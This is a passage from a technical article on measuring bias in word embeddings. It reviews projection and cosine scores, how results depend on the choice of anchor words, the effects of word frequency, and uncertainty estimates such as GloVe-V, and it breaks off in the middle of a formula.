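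In the ideal embedding, rarer words have longer vectors. "He" is more common than "she" in most English text, so an unbiased word with positive dot products would lean toward men.

Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. This is true for an unbiased word, since any score other than zero is too large, but for a biased word the same error can just as easily hide part of the bias. The full test subtracts one target group's score from the other's, which removes any error the groups share, while a difference of cosines for a single word has no such correction.

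### Whether to normalise

Normalising a vector rescales it to length 1. Normalising the target word's vector divides its score by a positive number, so it can't change the score's sign, but it can change how words rank. In the ideal embedding, two words with the same log ratio but different frequencies have vectors of different lengths, so their cosines differ. This is the main argument against normalising when the aim is to recover word counts. Consistent with this, *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) found that scores based on cosines vary with word frequency in a way that scores computed from PMI do not.

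Normalising the anchors can also change the sign. In the example with he = (4, 2), normalising both anchors first changes the concept direction to (−1, 1)/√2, and the target's score rises from 0 to 0.71. In the earlier example, normalising was appealing because it stopped the doubled length of the vector for "she" from moving "surgeon" to the women's side. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, which differ only in whether an anchor's length carries information that the score should keep.

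An auditor's choice between cosine and RIPA depends on the system being audited. A search engine that ranks words by cosine ignores vector lengths, so a cosine score describes its behaviour better than RIPA does. For a historian who wants a ratio of probabilities, RIPA has the stronger theoretical justification, but there is little evidence that it works better in practice.

In *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence*, Rekabsaz, West and colleagues (2018) compared both kinds of score with women's share of American occupations. They used one list of 40 occupations and another of 96, with SGNS and GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia. In all four comparisons, the difference of cosines had a slightly higher rank correlation with the employment figures than RIPA did, by 0.01 to 0.07. They built the RIPA direction by PCA but took plain averages for the cosines, so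 the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of normalisation.

### What training adds to the counts

Ethayarajh and colleagues measured "nurse" at 0.19 in Wikipedia's word counts and at 1.05 in the trained vectors as part of a comparison of three groups of words. They took the stereotyped and definitional words from lists of analogies by Bolukbasi and colleagues, such as "man is to woman as doctor is to nurse". The third group was a random selection of other words that occur at least 10,000 times. The table gives the average size of the lean, ignoring its direction.

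| Group | Number of words | From counts | From vectors | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered by definition | 164 | 0.231 | 0.522 | +0.291 |
| Stereotyped | 68 | 0.253 | 0.450 | +0.197 |
| Random frequent words | 200 | 0.125 | 0.119 | −0.006 |

Among the stereotyped words, "housekeeper" rose almost as much as "nurse", from 0.132 toward women in the counts to 0.927 in the vectors. "Doctor" fell from 0.135 toward women in the counts to 0.059 in the vectors. The increases for the first two groups were statistically significant, but the change for the random words was not.

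These figures depend on two constants that nobody observed directly. Ethayarajh and colleagues set λ to 1, partly citing Mimno and Thompson, although Mimno and Thompson had found that the two sets of vectors point in nearly opposite directions. They also used a single fitted number for the part of D that reflects how often the anchors appear near themselves. Changing λ multiplies every count-based score by the same factor, and changing the fitted number has a similar effect. If the true factor were 1.8 times as large, the stereotyped words would show no amplification, and the random words would have lost almost half of their lean. The difference between the two groups is therefore better supported than the claim that training amplifies the lean of stereotyped words and leaves that of random words unchanged.

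The choice of words may also account for some of the contrast. Bolukbasi and colleagues generated their analogies from word2vec vectors, so the lists may over-represent words whose gender associations SGNS exaggerates.

Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the amplification to shared neighbours, which are a case of second-order similarity. Two words have first-order similarity if they often appear together, and second-order similarity if they often appear with the same other words. "Toronto" and "Melbourne" have similar vectors because both appear in sentences about cities, even if few sentences mention both. In an SGNS embedding that satisfied all the assumptions, the dot product of two words would depend only on how often they occur together. But when a few hundred dimensions have to approximate the whole table of PMI values, words with similar rows end up closer than the PMI between them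 would justify.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not separate it from other effects of training. Rekabsaz and colleagues examined the mechanism more closely by reconstructing a long vector for each word from the SGNS vectors, with one entry per neighbour, to see which neighbours contributed most to a cosine-based score. For "nurse", the largest contributions toward women came from "midwife", "nurse", "matron", "nursing" and "Filipina". The largest toward men came from "enlisted", "surgeon", "sergeant", "apprenticed" and "electrician". Most of these words concern medicine, military service or trades, and are not gendered by definition.

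### Measuring first-order association directly

Rekabsaz and colleagues regard such contributions as contamination and propose using only a word's direct association with the anchors. In SGNS, they calculated this association from the trained word and neighbour vectors. The rank correlation with women's share of employment rose from 0.55 to 0.66 on the list of 40 occupations, and from 0.59 to 0.67 on the list of 96. In GloVe, it fell from 0.60 to 0.56 on the shorter list and rose from 0.39 to 0.42 on the longer one. Employment is also an imperfect standard for a measure of text, since writers may not mention men and women in an occupation in proportion to their numbers in it.

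One can also skip the embedding. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, calculated

log [p(w|A) / p(w|B)]

straight from the text, where A is a set of eight women's words and B a set of eight men's words. On Wikipedia, "nurse" scored 1.32, which means that it was 3.7 times as likely near the women's words as near the men's. No comparable sentence follows from a difference of cosines. The correlation with women's share of occupations was 0.69, against 0.71 for both SGNS and GloVe, so for this purpose training vectors added very little.

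Counting has the further advantage of a margin of error. The standard error of the log ratio is approximately

√(1/n(w, A) + 1/n(w, B))

where n(w, A) is the number of times the target appears near a word in A. In the earlier example, with 40 and 20 co-occurrences, the 95% confidence interval for the fourfold ratio runs from about 2.3 to 6.8. The vectors do not record how many co-occurrences lie behind a score, which is why Ethayarajh and colleagues attach no significance test to RIPA. Shuffling the anchor words between the two sets is a common substitute, but it has little power when the sets are small. When Valentini, Rosati and colleagues tried it on SGNS scores, only the two occupations that leaned most toward women differed significantly from zero. Their test on counts found a significant lean for most occupations.

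Second-order similarity is still useful when data are scarce. In a small archive, "nurse" may never appear near "she" but often appear near "sister" and "matron". A count-based score includes that evidence only if the researcher adds those words to the anchor set, while an embedding captures some of it automatically.

### Bias that remains when the projection is zero

Unlike Rekabsaz and colleagues, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) count a word's association with other stereotyped words as part of its gender bias. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, they argue that a projection score can miss this association. They tested this on two embeddings from which other researchers had tried to remove gender. In one, Bolukbasi and colleagues had set the gender projection to zero for every word that isn't gendered by definition. In the other, Jieyu Zhao and colleagues had trained GloVe to put gender information into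 one coordinate, which they could then drop.

Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that had leaned most toward women before the removal and the 500 that had leaned most toward men, then used a clustering program to split them into two groups based only on the altered vectors. The groups matched the words' original leanings with 92.5% accuracy in the first embedding and 85.6% in the second, compared with about 50% for guessing. A classifier trained on 1,000 strongly leaning words and tested on 4,000 others recovered the original leaning for 89% of them in the first embedding and 97% in the second. WEAT still found significant associations between women's names and family words, and men's names and career words.

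Removing the gender direction barely changes most distances between words, because it is only one direction out of 300. "Nurse" no longer leans toward "she", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg therefore scored each word by the percentage of its nearest neighbours that are stereotypically male or female. Before the removal, this percentage had a correlation of 0.74 with the projection score in the vectors of Bolukbasi and colleagues, so each measure left almost half of the variation in the other unexplained. After the removal, the percentage still had a correlation of 0.69 with the original projection score.

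However, the neighbour-based measure also depends on projection, because Gonen and Goldberg used projection scores from the unaltered embedding to decide which neighbours count as male or female. A poor choice of anchors would therefore affect both measures.

Ethayarajh and colleagues reply that removing the direction guarantees balance only for the word pairs used to define it. If g is the unit vector from "he" to "she", removal replaces w with w − (w · g)g. The new vector has equal dot products with "she" and "he". Its dot products with "waitress" and "waiter" can still differ, because the difference between those two words need not be parallel to g. Under certain conditions, the procedure is equivalent to training on a corpus that is unbiased with respect to the chosen pairs. Such a corpus could still contain many sentences that link nurses with receptionists and surgeons with sergeants.

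The reply is correct, but it also implies that Gonen and Goldberg are right about the practical risk. They worry mainly about a system that never receives the words "he" and "she" as input, such as a program that screens job applications and learns to favor words typical of men's résumés. A zero projection does not prevent that.

It is less clear how much of the remaining pattern should be called gender. The words that leaned most toward women included "petite", "mums", "bra" and "breastfeeding", and those that leaned most toward men included "rookie", "training_camp" and "journeyman". Subject alone could separate many of these words, with sport on one side and clothing and motherhood on the other. Someone studying attitudes in a text might want to exclude these differences, but an auditor usually can't, because a system can discriminate by subject just as effectively as by pronoun.

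## How much does the score depend on the anchor words?

The score depends heavily on the anchor words when the direction comes from a single pair. In one test, replacing "man" and "woman" with "king" and "queen" reversed the gender lean of 28% of professions. Averaging many pairs gives a more stable direction, but it can't remove a flaw that all the pairs share.

### Ten pairs and 320 professions

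Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, scored 320 professions in the Google News vectors with each of the ten anchor pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used. These pairs include she/he, woman/man, Mary/John and gal/guy. They did this for the difference of cosines, RIPA, and Gonen and Goldberg's neighbour-based measure.

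Kappa measures how much the ten word pairs agreed on which way each profession leaned. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. Kappa was 0.45 for the difference of cosines, 0.42 for RIPA and 0.29 for the neighbour-based measure. If half the professions leaned each way, a kappa of 0.45 would mean that two pairs typically agree on about 72% of them, compared with 50% by guessing. With the first two measures, only about a quarter of professions leaned the same way for all ten pairs. For example, RIPA put "surgeon" on the men's side with she/he and on the women's side with woman/man.

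The sizes of the scores changed too. Zhang and colleagues measured the changes against the standard deviation of the scores of 48,088 common words across all ten pairs. Changing the pair moved a profession's score by at least that much 69% of the time for the difference of cosines and 66% of the time for RIPA. These percentages make the problem look worse than it is. Two unrelated scores drawn from a normal distribution would differ by at least one standard deviation only 48% of the time, so the professions' scores must either be more spread out than those of ordinary words or move up and down together when the pair changes. A shift shared by all professions would not change their order.

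Next they capitalised the anchors, so that she/he became She/He, and separately replaced each profession with its plural, capitalised or upper-case form. The table gives the average agreement on the direction of the lean.

| What changed | Difference of cosines | RIPA | Neighbour-based measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The anchor pair | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Anchors capitalised | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
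| "professor" to "professors" | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| "professor" to "Professor" | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| "professor" to "PROFESSOR" | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

With she/he as anchors, the difference of cosines put "surgeon" on the men's side and "surgeons" on the women's. Capitalising she/he changed the scores relatively little, with an agreement of 0.80 for RIPA, but the scores from gal/guy and Gal/Guy agreed hardly better than chance (0.04). Some of these differences may reflect real features of the text. "Professor" with a capital often stands before a name, and "PROFESSOR" may come mostly from headings, so their neighbours can differ from those of "professor". But people who report that a corpus associates surgeons with men mean the claim to cover both "surgeon" and "surgeons".

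The choice of formula mattered less than the choice of pair. With the pair held fixed, agreement between RIPA and the difference of cosines averaged 0.83. It was 0.96 for female/male but only 0.69 for she/he and 0.64 for woman/man, which Zhang and colleagues consider among the most robust pairs. Normalising the anchors can therefore matter a good deal for these pairs.

Ethayarajh and colleagues argued that RIPA is robust to a change of anchor pair if the old and new pairs have roughly the same difference vector, and gave man/woman and king/queen as an example. When Zhang and colleagues made that swap, the RIPA scores of 91 of the 320 professions changed sign. The argument is sound when the difference vectors are parallel, but vectors that are only "roughly the same" can be far enough apart in angle to reverse a large share of the scores.

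### How similar directions give opposite signs

The ten pair differences had an average cosine of 0.5 with each other. This is high for word vectors, since differences between randomly chosen words had an average cosine of 0.00 and a standard deviation of 0.09. The pair differences still point in quite different directions, because a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees.

Suppose that vectors have two coordinates, the first for gender and the second for something unrelated, such as formality. Let the two concept directions be

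- woman − man: (0.87, 0.5)
- she − he: (0.87, −0.5)

Both have length 1 and their cosine is 0.87² − 0.5², or about 0.5. They agree about gender and differ only in the second coordinate. Now score two words:

| Word | Vector | With woman/man | With she/he | With the average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (3, 1) | 3.1 | 2.1 | 3 |
| surgeon | (−1, 3) | 0.6 | −2.4 | −1 |

"Nurse" has a large gender coordinate, so its score stays on the women's side when the anchor words change. "Surgeon" has a small gender coordinate and a large second coordinate, so the sign of its score depends on the part of each direction that is unrelated to gender.

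We can also estimate how common such reversals should be from the angle between the two directions. Each direction has a boundary at right angles to it, where the score is zero. If two directions are 60 degrees apart, so are their boundaries, and words that fall between the boundaries get opposite signs. These words lie in two wedges of 60 degrees each, which make up a third of the full circle, so a third of words would change sign if word vectors pointed equally in all directions. The 28% that changed with king/queen is close to this.

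Even if we ignore the signs of the scores, because zero is not a natural boundary, the two directions may order the words differently. If the word vectors were spread equally in all directions, the correlation between scores on the two directions would equal the cosine between them, which is only 0.5 here.

For each of the ten pairs, Zhang and colleagues measured how closely its direction aligned with those of the other nine and how well its profession scores agreed with theirs. The two measures were highly correlated for every pair, as the geometry predicts, so a researcher can spot unreliable pairs before scoring any target words.

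Similarity between the two anchors causes a different problem in analogies such as "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". "Man" and "woman" have a cosine of 0.77, so subtracting one and adding the other moves the vector for "computer programmer" only a short way, and the answer will be one of its neighbours. "Homemaker" is one of them, with a cosine of 0.50 to "computer programmer". Zhang and colleagues conclude that the analogy reflects similarity and not bias, and note that "man is to apple as woman is to" gives "apples". Their argument greatly weakens the analogy as evidence of bias but doesn't fully refute it, because the small step from "man" to "woman" can still decide which of the nearby words comes first.

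### Where published anchor sets come from

Most studies use more than one pair of anchor words, often taken from an earlier paper. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 anchor sets from 18 highly cited papers and traced their origins. Some papers combined several sources. Seven used words from the corpus under study, seven reused words from earlier work on bias, six borrowed from psychology and other social sciences, and five used words the researchers picked by hand. A few used dictionaries, crowd workers or government statistics.

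Some of the sets had obvious faults. The set for domestic work contained "mom" and "mum", so a test of whether a text links women with domestic work would partly compare words for women with other words for women. A set for ugliness contained "fat" and "wrinkled", which builds a prejudice into the measure. A widely used set of unpleasant words includes "cancer", which may appear near a group's name in some texts because the group has a higher rate of it.

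Antoniak and Mimno then trained SGNS vectors on small corpora of the kind a historian or sociologist might use, including newspaper articles and two genres of book reviews. They trained each model 20 times on resampled documents and measured how similar each of six published sets of women's words was to an average of unpleasant words. All six sets gave similar results in reviews of romance novels, but the results varied widely in reviews of history and biography. A scholar comparing the two genres could therefore reach different conclusions depending on the set used. One of the six sets consisted of stereotyped occupations such as "nanny" and "socialite", which arguably represent a different concept from the other sets.

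van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, repeated the study. The original code was not public, so they wrote their own and asked Antoniak about missing details. They reproduced most of the results, including the large differences between sets of women's words.

### Shuffling the pairs

*Bad Seeds* also tested whether it matters how the anchor words are paired. With the usual gender pairs, the first principal component explained far more of the variance than any other. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the pairs, so that "woman" might go with "his", no single component dominated. For pairs such as "richest" and "poorest", the first component explained more variance after shuffling than before. For some sets of names, shuffling made no significant difference.

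Shuffling the word pairs can make PCA find the wrong direction. In a space where the first coordinate is gender and the second is parenthood, let woman = (1, 0), man = (−1, 0), mother = (1, 3) and father = (−1, 3). The differences woman − man and mother − father are both (2, 0), which is pure gender. If man and father are swapped, woman − father is (2, −3) and mother − man is (2, 3). The squared gender parts then add up to 8 and the squared parenthood parts to 18, so the first component is parenthood.

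van der Togt and colleagues saw something like this in the newspaper vectors. On the shuffled component, "she" and "his" ranked next to each other at the top, and "mother" and "boyfriend" were at the same end. The component still had to do with gendered words, but it no longer separated women's words from men's.

This is a weakness of PCA, not of projection scores in general. In the example, the average of the two shuffled differences is still (2, 0), because the parenthood parts cancel. The shuffled-pair test is therefore not a problem for researchers who use averages.

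### Sets that are too similar

A direction is also hard to find if the two anchor sets resemble each other. Antoniak and Mimno generated many random sets, each a noun and its four nearest neighbours, and paired them up. In Wikipedia text, the more similar the two sets were, the less variance the first principal component explained, with a correlation of −0.67. Van der Togt and colleagues also found a negative relation in Wikipedia and newspaper text, but in the two corpora of book reviews the relation was almost absent or slightly positive.

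A second measure, coherence, gave a more consistent result. It is the gap between the average ranks of the two anchor sets when the whole vocabulary is ranked along the concept direction, scaled from 0 to 1. Antoniak and Mimno found a coherence of 0.91 for female and male relatives in Wikipedia text, but only 0.05 for two published sets of surnames meant to represent Black and white Americans. Both surname sets contained "Harris" and "Robinson". In the reproduction, pairs of anchor sets that were more similar to each other had lower coherence in all four corpora.

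Low coherence is a good reason to reject an anchor set, but high coherence is only weak support for using it. The anchors define the direction, so the two groups of anchor words will usually lie far apart on it. In the newspaper vectors, coherence rounded to 1 when a set of units of length was paired with a set containing "example" and "instance", although these sets are not opposite ends of any recognizable concept.

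Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman (2022), in *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes*, proposed a check that avoids this circularity. It leaves out one anchor, builds the direction from the rest, and tests whether the omitted word falls nearer its own end. An anchor that fails is a candidate for removal.

Antoniak and Mimno list other features that can make a set unstable, including the number of words, their frequency and their part of speech. They cite work by João Sedoc and Lyle Ungar (2019) in which names and pronouns produced different directions, and some directions captured age instead of gender. They advise tracing where a set came from, publishing it in full with the reasons for it, and comparing its results with those of other sets for the same concept. The comparison seems the most useful, because shuffling words between the two ends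 of a single set can't show how the results would change with words outside that set.

### What averaging can and cannot fix

In the "surgeon" example, averaging the two directions cancelled the irrelevant coordinate. How far this works with more pairs depends on how well they align. Suppose that every pair difference has length 1 and that any two of them have a cosine of ρ. Take two separate sets of n pairs and add up the differences in each. The dot product of the two sums is n²ρ, and each sum has a squared length of n + n(n − 1)ρ. The cosine between the two averaged directions is therefore

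nρ / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Psychologists use the same formula to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when it has more questions. With ρ = 0.5, as in the Google News vectors, it gives:

| Pairs in each set | Cosine between the two directions | Share of random words that change sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 23% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 14% |

Two researchers who each averaged ten pairs of this quality would agree much better than two who each used one pair, but their scores would still differ in sign for one in seven random words. If ρ were only 0.1, averaging ten pairs would give a cosine of 0.53, barely better than with a single gender pair.

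Direct evidence on whether using more pairs of anchor words helps is limited. In the sentiment test by An and colleagues, ten pairs did about as well as the best single pair and far better than the worst. According to Antoniak and Mimno, Kozlowski and colleagues found small improvements from adding pairs. The main benefit of using several pairs may therefore be protection against relying on a bad one.

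Averaging over several pairs of anchor words cancels only what varies from pair to pair. *Whose Centre Holds?* (2026) questions an assumption behind subtracting one anchor word's vector from the other's, that the two ends of a scale are symmetrical and equally informative. Writers may treat whiteness as the default and mention race only for other groups. Words for white people could then lie closer to the middle of the vocabulary than words for Black people, and scores could favor one end whichever pairs the researcher averaged.

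### Does alignment predict a good direction?

The formula is a reason to check ρ before using an anchor set. Andrei Boutyline and Ethan Johnston (2023), in *Forging Better Axes*, compared several such checks by how well they explained the accuracy of the resulting direction. The best was PairDir, which measures how nearly parallel the pair differences are. The software tool text2map calculates PairDir, and its documentation, *Evaluate anchor sets in defining semantic directions*, quotes Boutyline and Johnston's finding that PairDir "consistently outperforms other reliability metrics". Researchers can calculate it from the anchor vectors alone, without human ratings.

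Parallel differences can still be misleading. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) points out that differences between words from two broad classes tend to be similar even if the words are paired wrongly. France − London resembles China − Ottawa because each is a country minus a capital. This is partly useful for bias scores, because the aim is to find what separates women's words from men's words as classes. But if all the women's words were first names and all the men's words were job titles, the differences might align very well while measuring the contrast between names and job titles instead of gender.

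*A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces* (Taylor, Stoltz and colleagues, 2025) offers a check that doesn't depend on pairs. The method simulates a series of documents in which other words gradually replace the anchors, and measures how steeply the documents' similarity to the concept falls. A steep slope means the anchors indicate the concept much better than other words do. The paper validates the measure on expert and crowd-sourced dictionaries and on expert-labelled social media posts.

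Alignment also seems to matter inside language models. A steering vector is a concept direction added to a model's hidden states to change its behavior. It is often computed by averaging the differences between hidden states for paired examples with and without that behavior. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested such vectors in Llama 2-7B-Chat, released in 2023, on 36 datasets of assistant behavior and personality. Steering was more reliable for behaviors whose paired differences had higher cosine similarity to one another.

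This supports the idea behind PairDir, but Braun changed a model's output rather than scoring words, and used one older model, so the result may not hold for word scores or current models. Braun also found that seven kinds of training prompt gave vectors pointing in noticeably different directions, yet the vectors worked about equally well. High agreement among the examples in one set therefore doesn't mean that another set would give the same direction.

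### Fitting the direction to human ratings

If anchors alone give a poor direction, human ratings can help correct it. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, used the ratings that Grand and colleagues had collected, such as animals rated by size and clothing by cost. They looked for a direction along which each word's projection, after rescaling, would match its rating.

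Ratings alone could not determine a single direction. Most categories have about 50 words, while a GloVe vector has 300 coordinates, so many directions fit the ratings perfectly. The researchers could get a perfect fit even after scrambling which rating belonged to which word. They therefore gave the anchor words extreme ratings, added them to the rated words, and penalised directions far from the average anchor difference.

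Each direction was fitted on four fifths of the words and tested by how often it put pairs of the remaining words in the same order as people did, where guessing gives 0.5. In GloVe vectors, accuracy averaged 0.64 with anchor words alone, 0.54 with human ratings alone and 0.80 with both. Adding ratings helped most where the anchors had done worst, raising accuracy for American states ranked by cost from 0.46 to 0.83. It made almost no difference for gender, where accuracy rose from 0.85 to 0.86 for professions and stayed at 0.87 for first names.

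The increase from 0.64 to 0.80 probably overstates the improvement. About nine in ten of the comparisons were between a new word and a word used in the fitting. A model that reproduced the ratings of the fitted words and put every new word in the middle would get about three quarters of these right without using any information about the new words. The combined method's squared error is less impressive, at 0.7 against roughly 1 for giving every word the average rating.

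People's ratings are a sensible standard for correcting a direction that measures the size of animals, but for bias, Erk and Apidianaki warn that raters may have social biases of their own. A direction fitted to present-day opinions about professions would not measure well what was associated with women in a corpus from 1900, because it would pull the scores toward the raters' opinions.

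## Why are the scores of rare words less certain?

A word that occurs only a few times in the text gets an imprecise score, even when the anchor words are well chosen. Its vector depends on a handful of sentences, and a few more or fewer could change the sign of its score. This error is random, so it can raise or lower the score.

### Three sentences against one

Suppose "she" and "he" are equally common in a corpus. "Glazier" appears three times near "she" and once near "he", while "teacher" appears 3,000 times near "she" and 1,000 times near "he". Both words have the same log ratio, but the earlier formula for its standard error, √(1/n(w, she) + 1/n(w, he)), gives very different results:

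| | Near "she" | Near "he" | Log ratio | Standard error | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| glazier | 3 | 1 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 0.3 to 29 |
| teacher | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1.10 | 0.04 | 2.8 to 3.2 |

The formula is rough for such small counts, but simple probability supports the same conclusion. If a word is equally likely to appear near either pronoun, four co-occurrences will split 3 to 1 or 4 to 0, in either direction, in ten cases out of sixteen. One more sentence with "he" would halve the ratio for "glazier" but barely change the ratio for "teacher". Even the wide interval may be too narrow because it treats the sentences as independent, and four sentences from one novel about a glazier are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

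Counts this small are common. Wilson and Schakel used 482 million words of Wikipedia in *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings* (2015), and "she" made up between 0.11% and 0.22% of them. A word that occurs 128 times has 2,560 neighbours within ten words on either side, and "she" would be among them only three to six times by chance.

An embedding uses the counts of all a word's neighbours, not only the pronouns, which helps, but those counts are noisy too. Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, measured a word's information gain, which is its average PMI with its neighbours and shows how far the mix of words around it differs from the mix in the whole corpus. They then shuffled the corpus ten times and measured it again. Shuffling destroys every real association, so with unlimited text the information gain would be zero for all words,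 but for rare words it was very large.

The scores of rare words are less certain because a single co-occurrence can produce a high PMI. If a word occurs only once and has 20 neighbours, each neighbour makes up 5% of its context. A neighbour that normally makes up a millionth of the text is then 50,000 times as common as expected, which gives a PMI of 10.8.

### Few steps from a random start

Training also adds randomness. Oyama and colleagues drew each coordinate of an SGNS word's starting vector at random between −0.5 and 0.5, then divided it by the number of dimensions. With 300 dimensions, the starting vector is about 0.017 long. Each occurrence of the word then moves its vector by small steps, which depend on its neighbours and on randomly drawn words. The random effects largely cancel over the millions of steps taken for a common word, but less so over the few taken for a rare word.

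*Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) found that, in language models, most of the less frequent words ended training with vectors still correlated with their random starting vectors. Only the 100 most common words had lost all correlation. The correlation may be weaker in SGNS, because its starting vectors are so short that a modest number of training steps can outweigh them. But for a rare word, the direction of those steps still depends on a few sentences and a few random draws.

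Wilson and Schakel tested how many occurrences a word needs for a reliable vector. They used CBOW, the version of word2vec that predicts a word from its neighbours. They scattered a made-up word, VOID, at random through the text and divided its occurrences among a series of labels, each about half as frequent as the one before. Since all the labels appeared in equally meaningless contexts, their vectors should have pointed the same way. The vectors of the six most frequent labels pointed in similar directions, but those of the seventh to the thirteenth were almost at right angles to one another, as random vectors would be. Based on the design's proportions, the seventh label occurred roughly 19,000 times and the thirteenth roughly 300 times.

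The results were much better for real words. When Wilson and Schakel divided words such as "protestant" and "squad" in the same way, the direction of the vectors changed only gradually, down to labels with little more than 128 occurrences. A word with distinctive neighbours therefore needs far fewer examples than one that can appear anywhere, and vectors don't all become reliable at the same frequency.

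### Do rare words have long or short vectors?

The published answers conflict, partly because researchers measured different kinds of vectors and different ranges of frequency.

Schakel and Wilson (2015), in *Measuring Word Significance using Distributed Representations of Words*, trained skip-gram on the titles and abstracts of about 29,000 physics papers. Vector length rose with frequency up to about 30 occurrences and then fell. Names of months show the rise because most of them appear in the same context, the date of a conference. "October" occurred 11 times and had a vector length of 3.83, while "June" occurred 73 times and had a length of 5.95. The fall comes from words with varied neighbours, whose training steps point in different directions and partly cancel. "May", which is usually a verb, occurred 2,229 times and had a length of 2.23, and "the" occurred 257,866 times and had a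 length of 1.49.

Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, found the opposite trend among common words. Their theory predicts

log p(w) ≈ ‖w‖² / (2d) − log Z

where d is the number of dimensions and Z is a constant, so a more frequent word must have a longer vector. On Wikipedia, the squared length and the log of the frequency had a correlation of 0.75. They measured this on vectors from their own training method, called SN, and left out every word with fewer than 1,000 occurrences. The result therefore doesn't apply to SGNS or to rare words.

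In *Zipfian Whitening*, Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024) explain why the methods differ. In Arora and colleagues' model, the vector has to account for how common a word is, because nothing else in the formula does. SGNS already allows for frequency by comparing real neighbours with words drawn according to their frequency, so the vector only has to express how a word's neighbours differ from the average. "The" can appear near almost anything, so its vector can be short.

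Oyama and colleagues confirmed this for SGNS. After 100 passes through a corpus of 17 million words, a word's information gain accounted for 83% of the variation in its vector's squared length among words with more than 1,000 occurrences. Rarer words generally had longer vectors, partly because they are more distinctive and partly because of the sampling noise that remains after shuffling. After only 10 passes through Wikipedia, however, vectors were shorter again for words with fewer than about 100 occurrences. Oyama and colleagues attribute this to too little training.

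| Vectors | Words covered | As frequency rises, length |
|---|---|---|
| SN, Wikipedia (Arora and colleagues) | 1,000 occurrences or more | rises |
| CBOW, same contexts (Wilson and Schakel) | labels with 128 or more | rises |
| Skip-gram, physics (Schakel and Wilson) | all | rises to about 30 occurrences, then falls |
| SGNS, Wikipedia, 10 passes (Oyama and colleagues) | 10 or more | rises to about 100, then falls |
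| SGNS, Wikipedia, 100 passes (Oyama and colleagues) | 10 or more | generally falls |

In their proof that WEAT requires equally frequent anchors, Ethayarajh and colleagues cite the relation between vector length and word frequency found by Arora and colleagues. The proof only requires length to depend on frequency, so it holds whether length rises or falls as frequency increases. But the sign of the relation determines whether the rarer or the more common anchor gets the larger cosine, so it should be established for the kind of vectors under study.

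The length of a word's vector scales its projection score but not its cosine. If "October" and "June" both had a cosine of 0.1 with some direction, their projection scores would be 0.38 and 0.60, although the two words differ mainly in how often conferences take place in those months. A rare word with a short vector gets a projection score near zero whichever way the vector points. So a score near zero may mean that the word is balanced, or that the program has barely trained its vector.

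The cosine removes this shrinkage but magnifies the noise in short vectors. Suppose sampling noise moves a vector by 0.3 along the concept direction. The projection score changes by 0.3 whatever the vector's length. If the vector was perpendicular to the direction, its cosine changes from 0 to about 0.29 if its length was 1, but only to 0.06 if its length was 5. A list of the most extreme words by cosine can therefore include some rare words by chance.

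### GloVe-V: a margin of error for each vector

Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, developed a way to calculate this uncertainty for GloVe, called GloVe-V. GloVe chooses its vectors and constants to minimise the sum, over all pairs of words that occur together, of

f × [w · c + b(w) + b(c) − log X]²

where X is the number of times word w and neighbour c occur together, with distant neighbours counting for less. The weight f is (X/100)^¾ when X is below 100 and 1 otherwise.

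GloVe-V treats the neighbour vectors and the constants as if they were known exactly. Finding the best vector for one word then becomes an ordinary weighted regression. Each different neighbour supplies one observation, the log of its count, and the word's coordinates are the unknown coefficients. Regression theory gives a covariance matrix for those coefficients, which is a table of how much each coordinate may be off and how the errors go together:

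Σ = σ² × [f₁c₁c₁ᵀ + f₂c₂c₂ᵀ + … + fₘcₘcₘᵀ]⁻¹

Here m is the number of different neighbours, and each ccᵀ is the table of products of a neighbour vector's coordinates. The factor σ² measures how badly the vector fits the counts:

σ² = (f₁r₁² + f₂r₂² + … + fₘrₘ²) / (m − d)

where each r is the gap between an observed log count and the fitted value. More neighbours and larger counts increase the sum in the first formula, and its inverse shrinks.

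Because the formula divides by m − d, it only works for words that have more distinct neighbours (m) than their vectors have dimensions (d). In an archive of New York Times articles, 36% of words met this condition with 300-dimensional vectors and 96% with 50-dimensional vectors. When m is only slightly larger than d, the inverse becomes numerically unstable, and GloVe-V drops the dimensions that are mostly noise. Dropping them assigns no variance to the directions with the least data, so GloVe-V may understate the uncertainty of the rarest words it covers.

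For a fixed concept direction g, the variance of the projection score w · g is gᵀΣg. In the earlier two-dimensional example, g was (−1, 1)/√2 and "nurse" scored 1.41. Suppose its coordinates have variances of 0.04 and 0.09 and a covariance of 0.01. Then

gᵀΣg = (0.04 − 2 × 0.01 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.055

The standard error is the square root of the variance, 0.23, and the 95% interval runs from 0.95 to 1.87. If a rarer word had the same position but variances and covariance 25 times as large, its interval would run from −0.88 to 3.71.

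The anchors are uncertain too. GloVe-V assumes that errors in different words' vectors are independent, so their contributions add up. For the unscaled score w · (x − y), the variance is approximately

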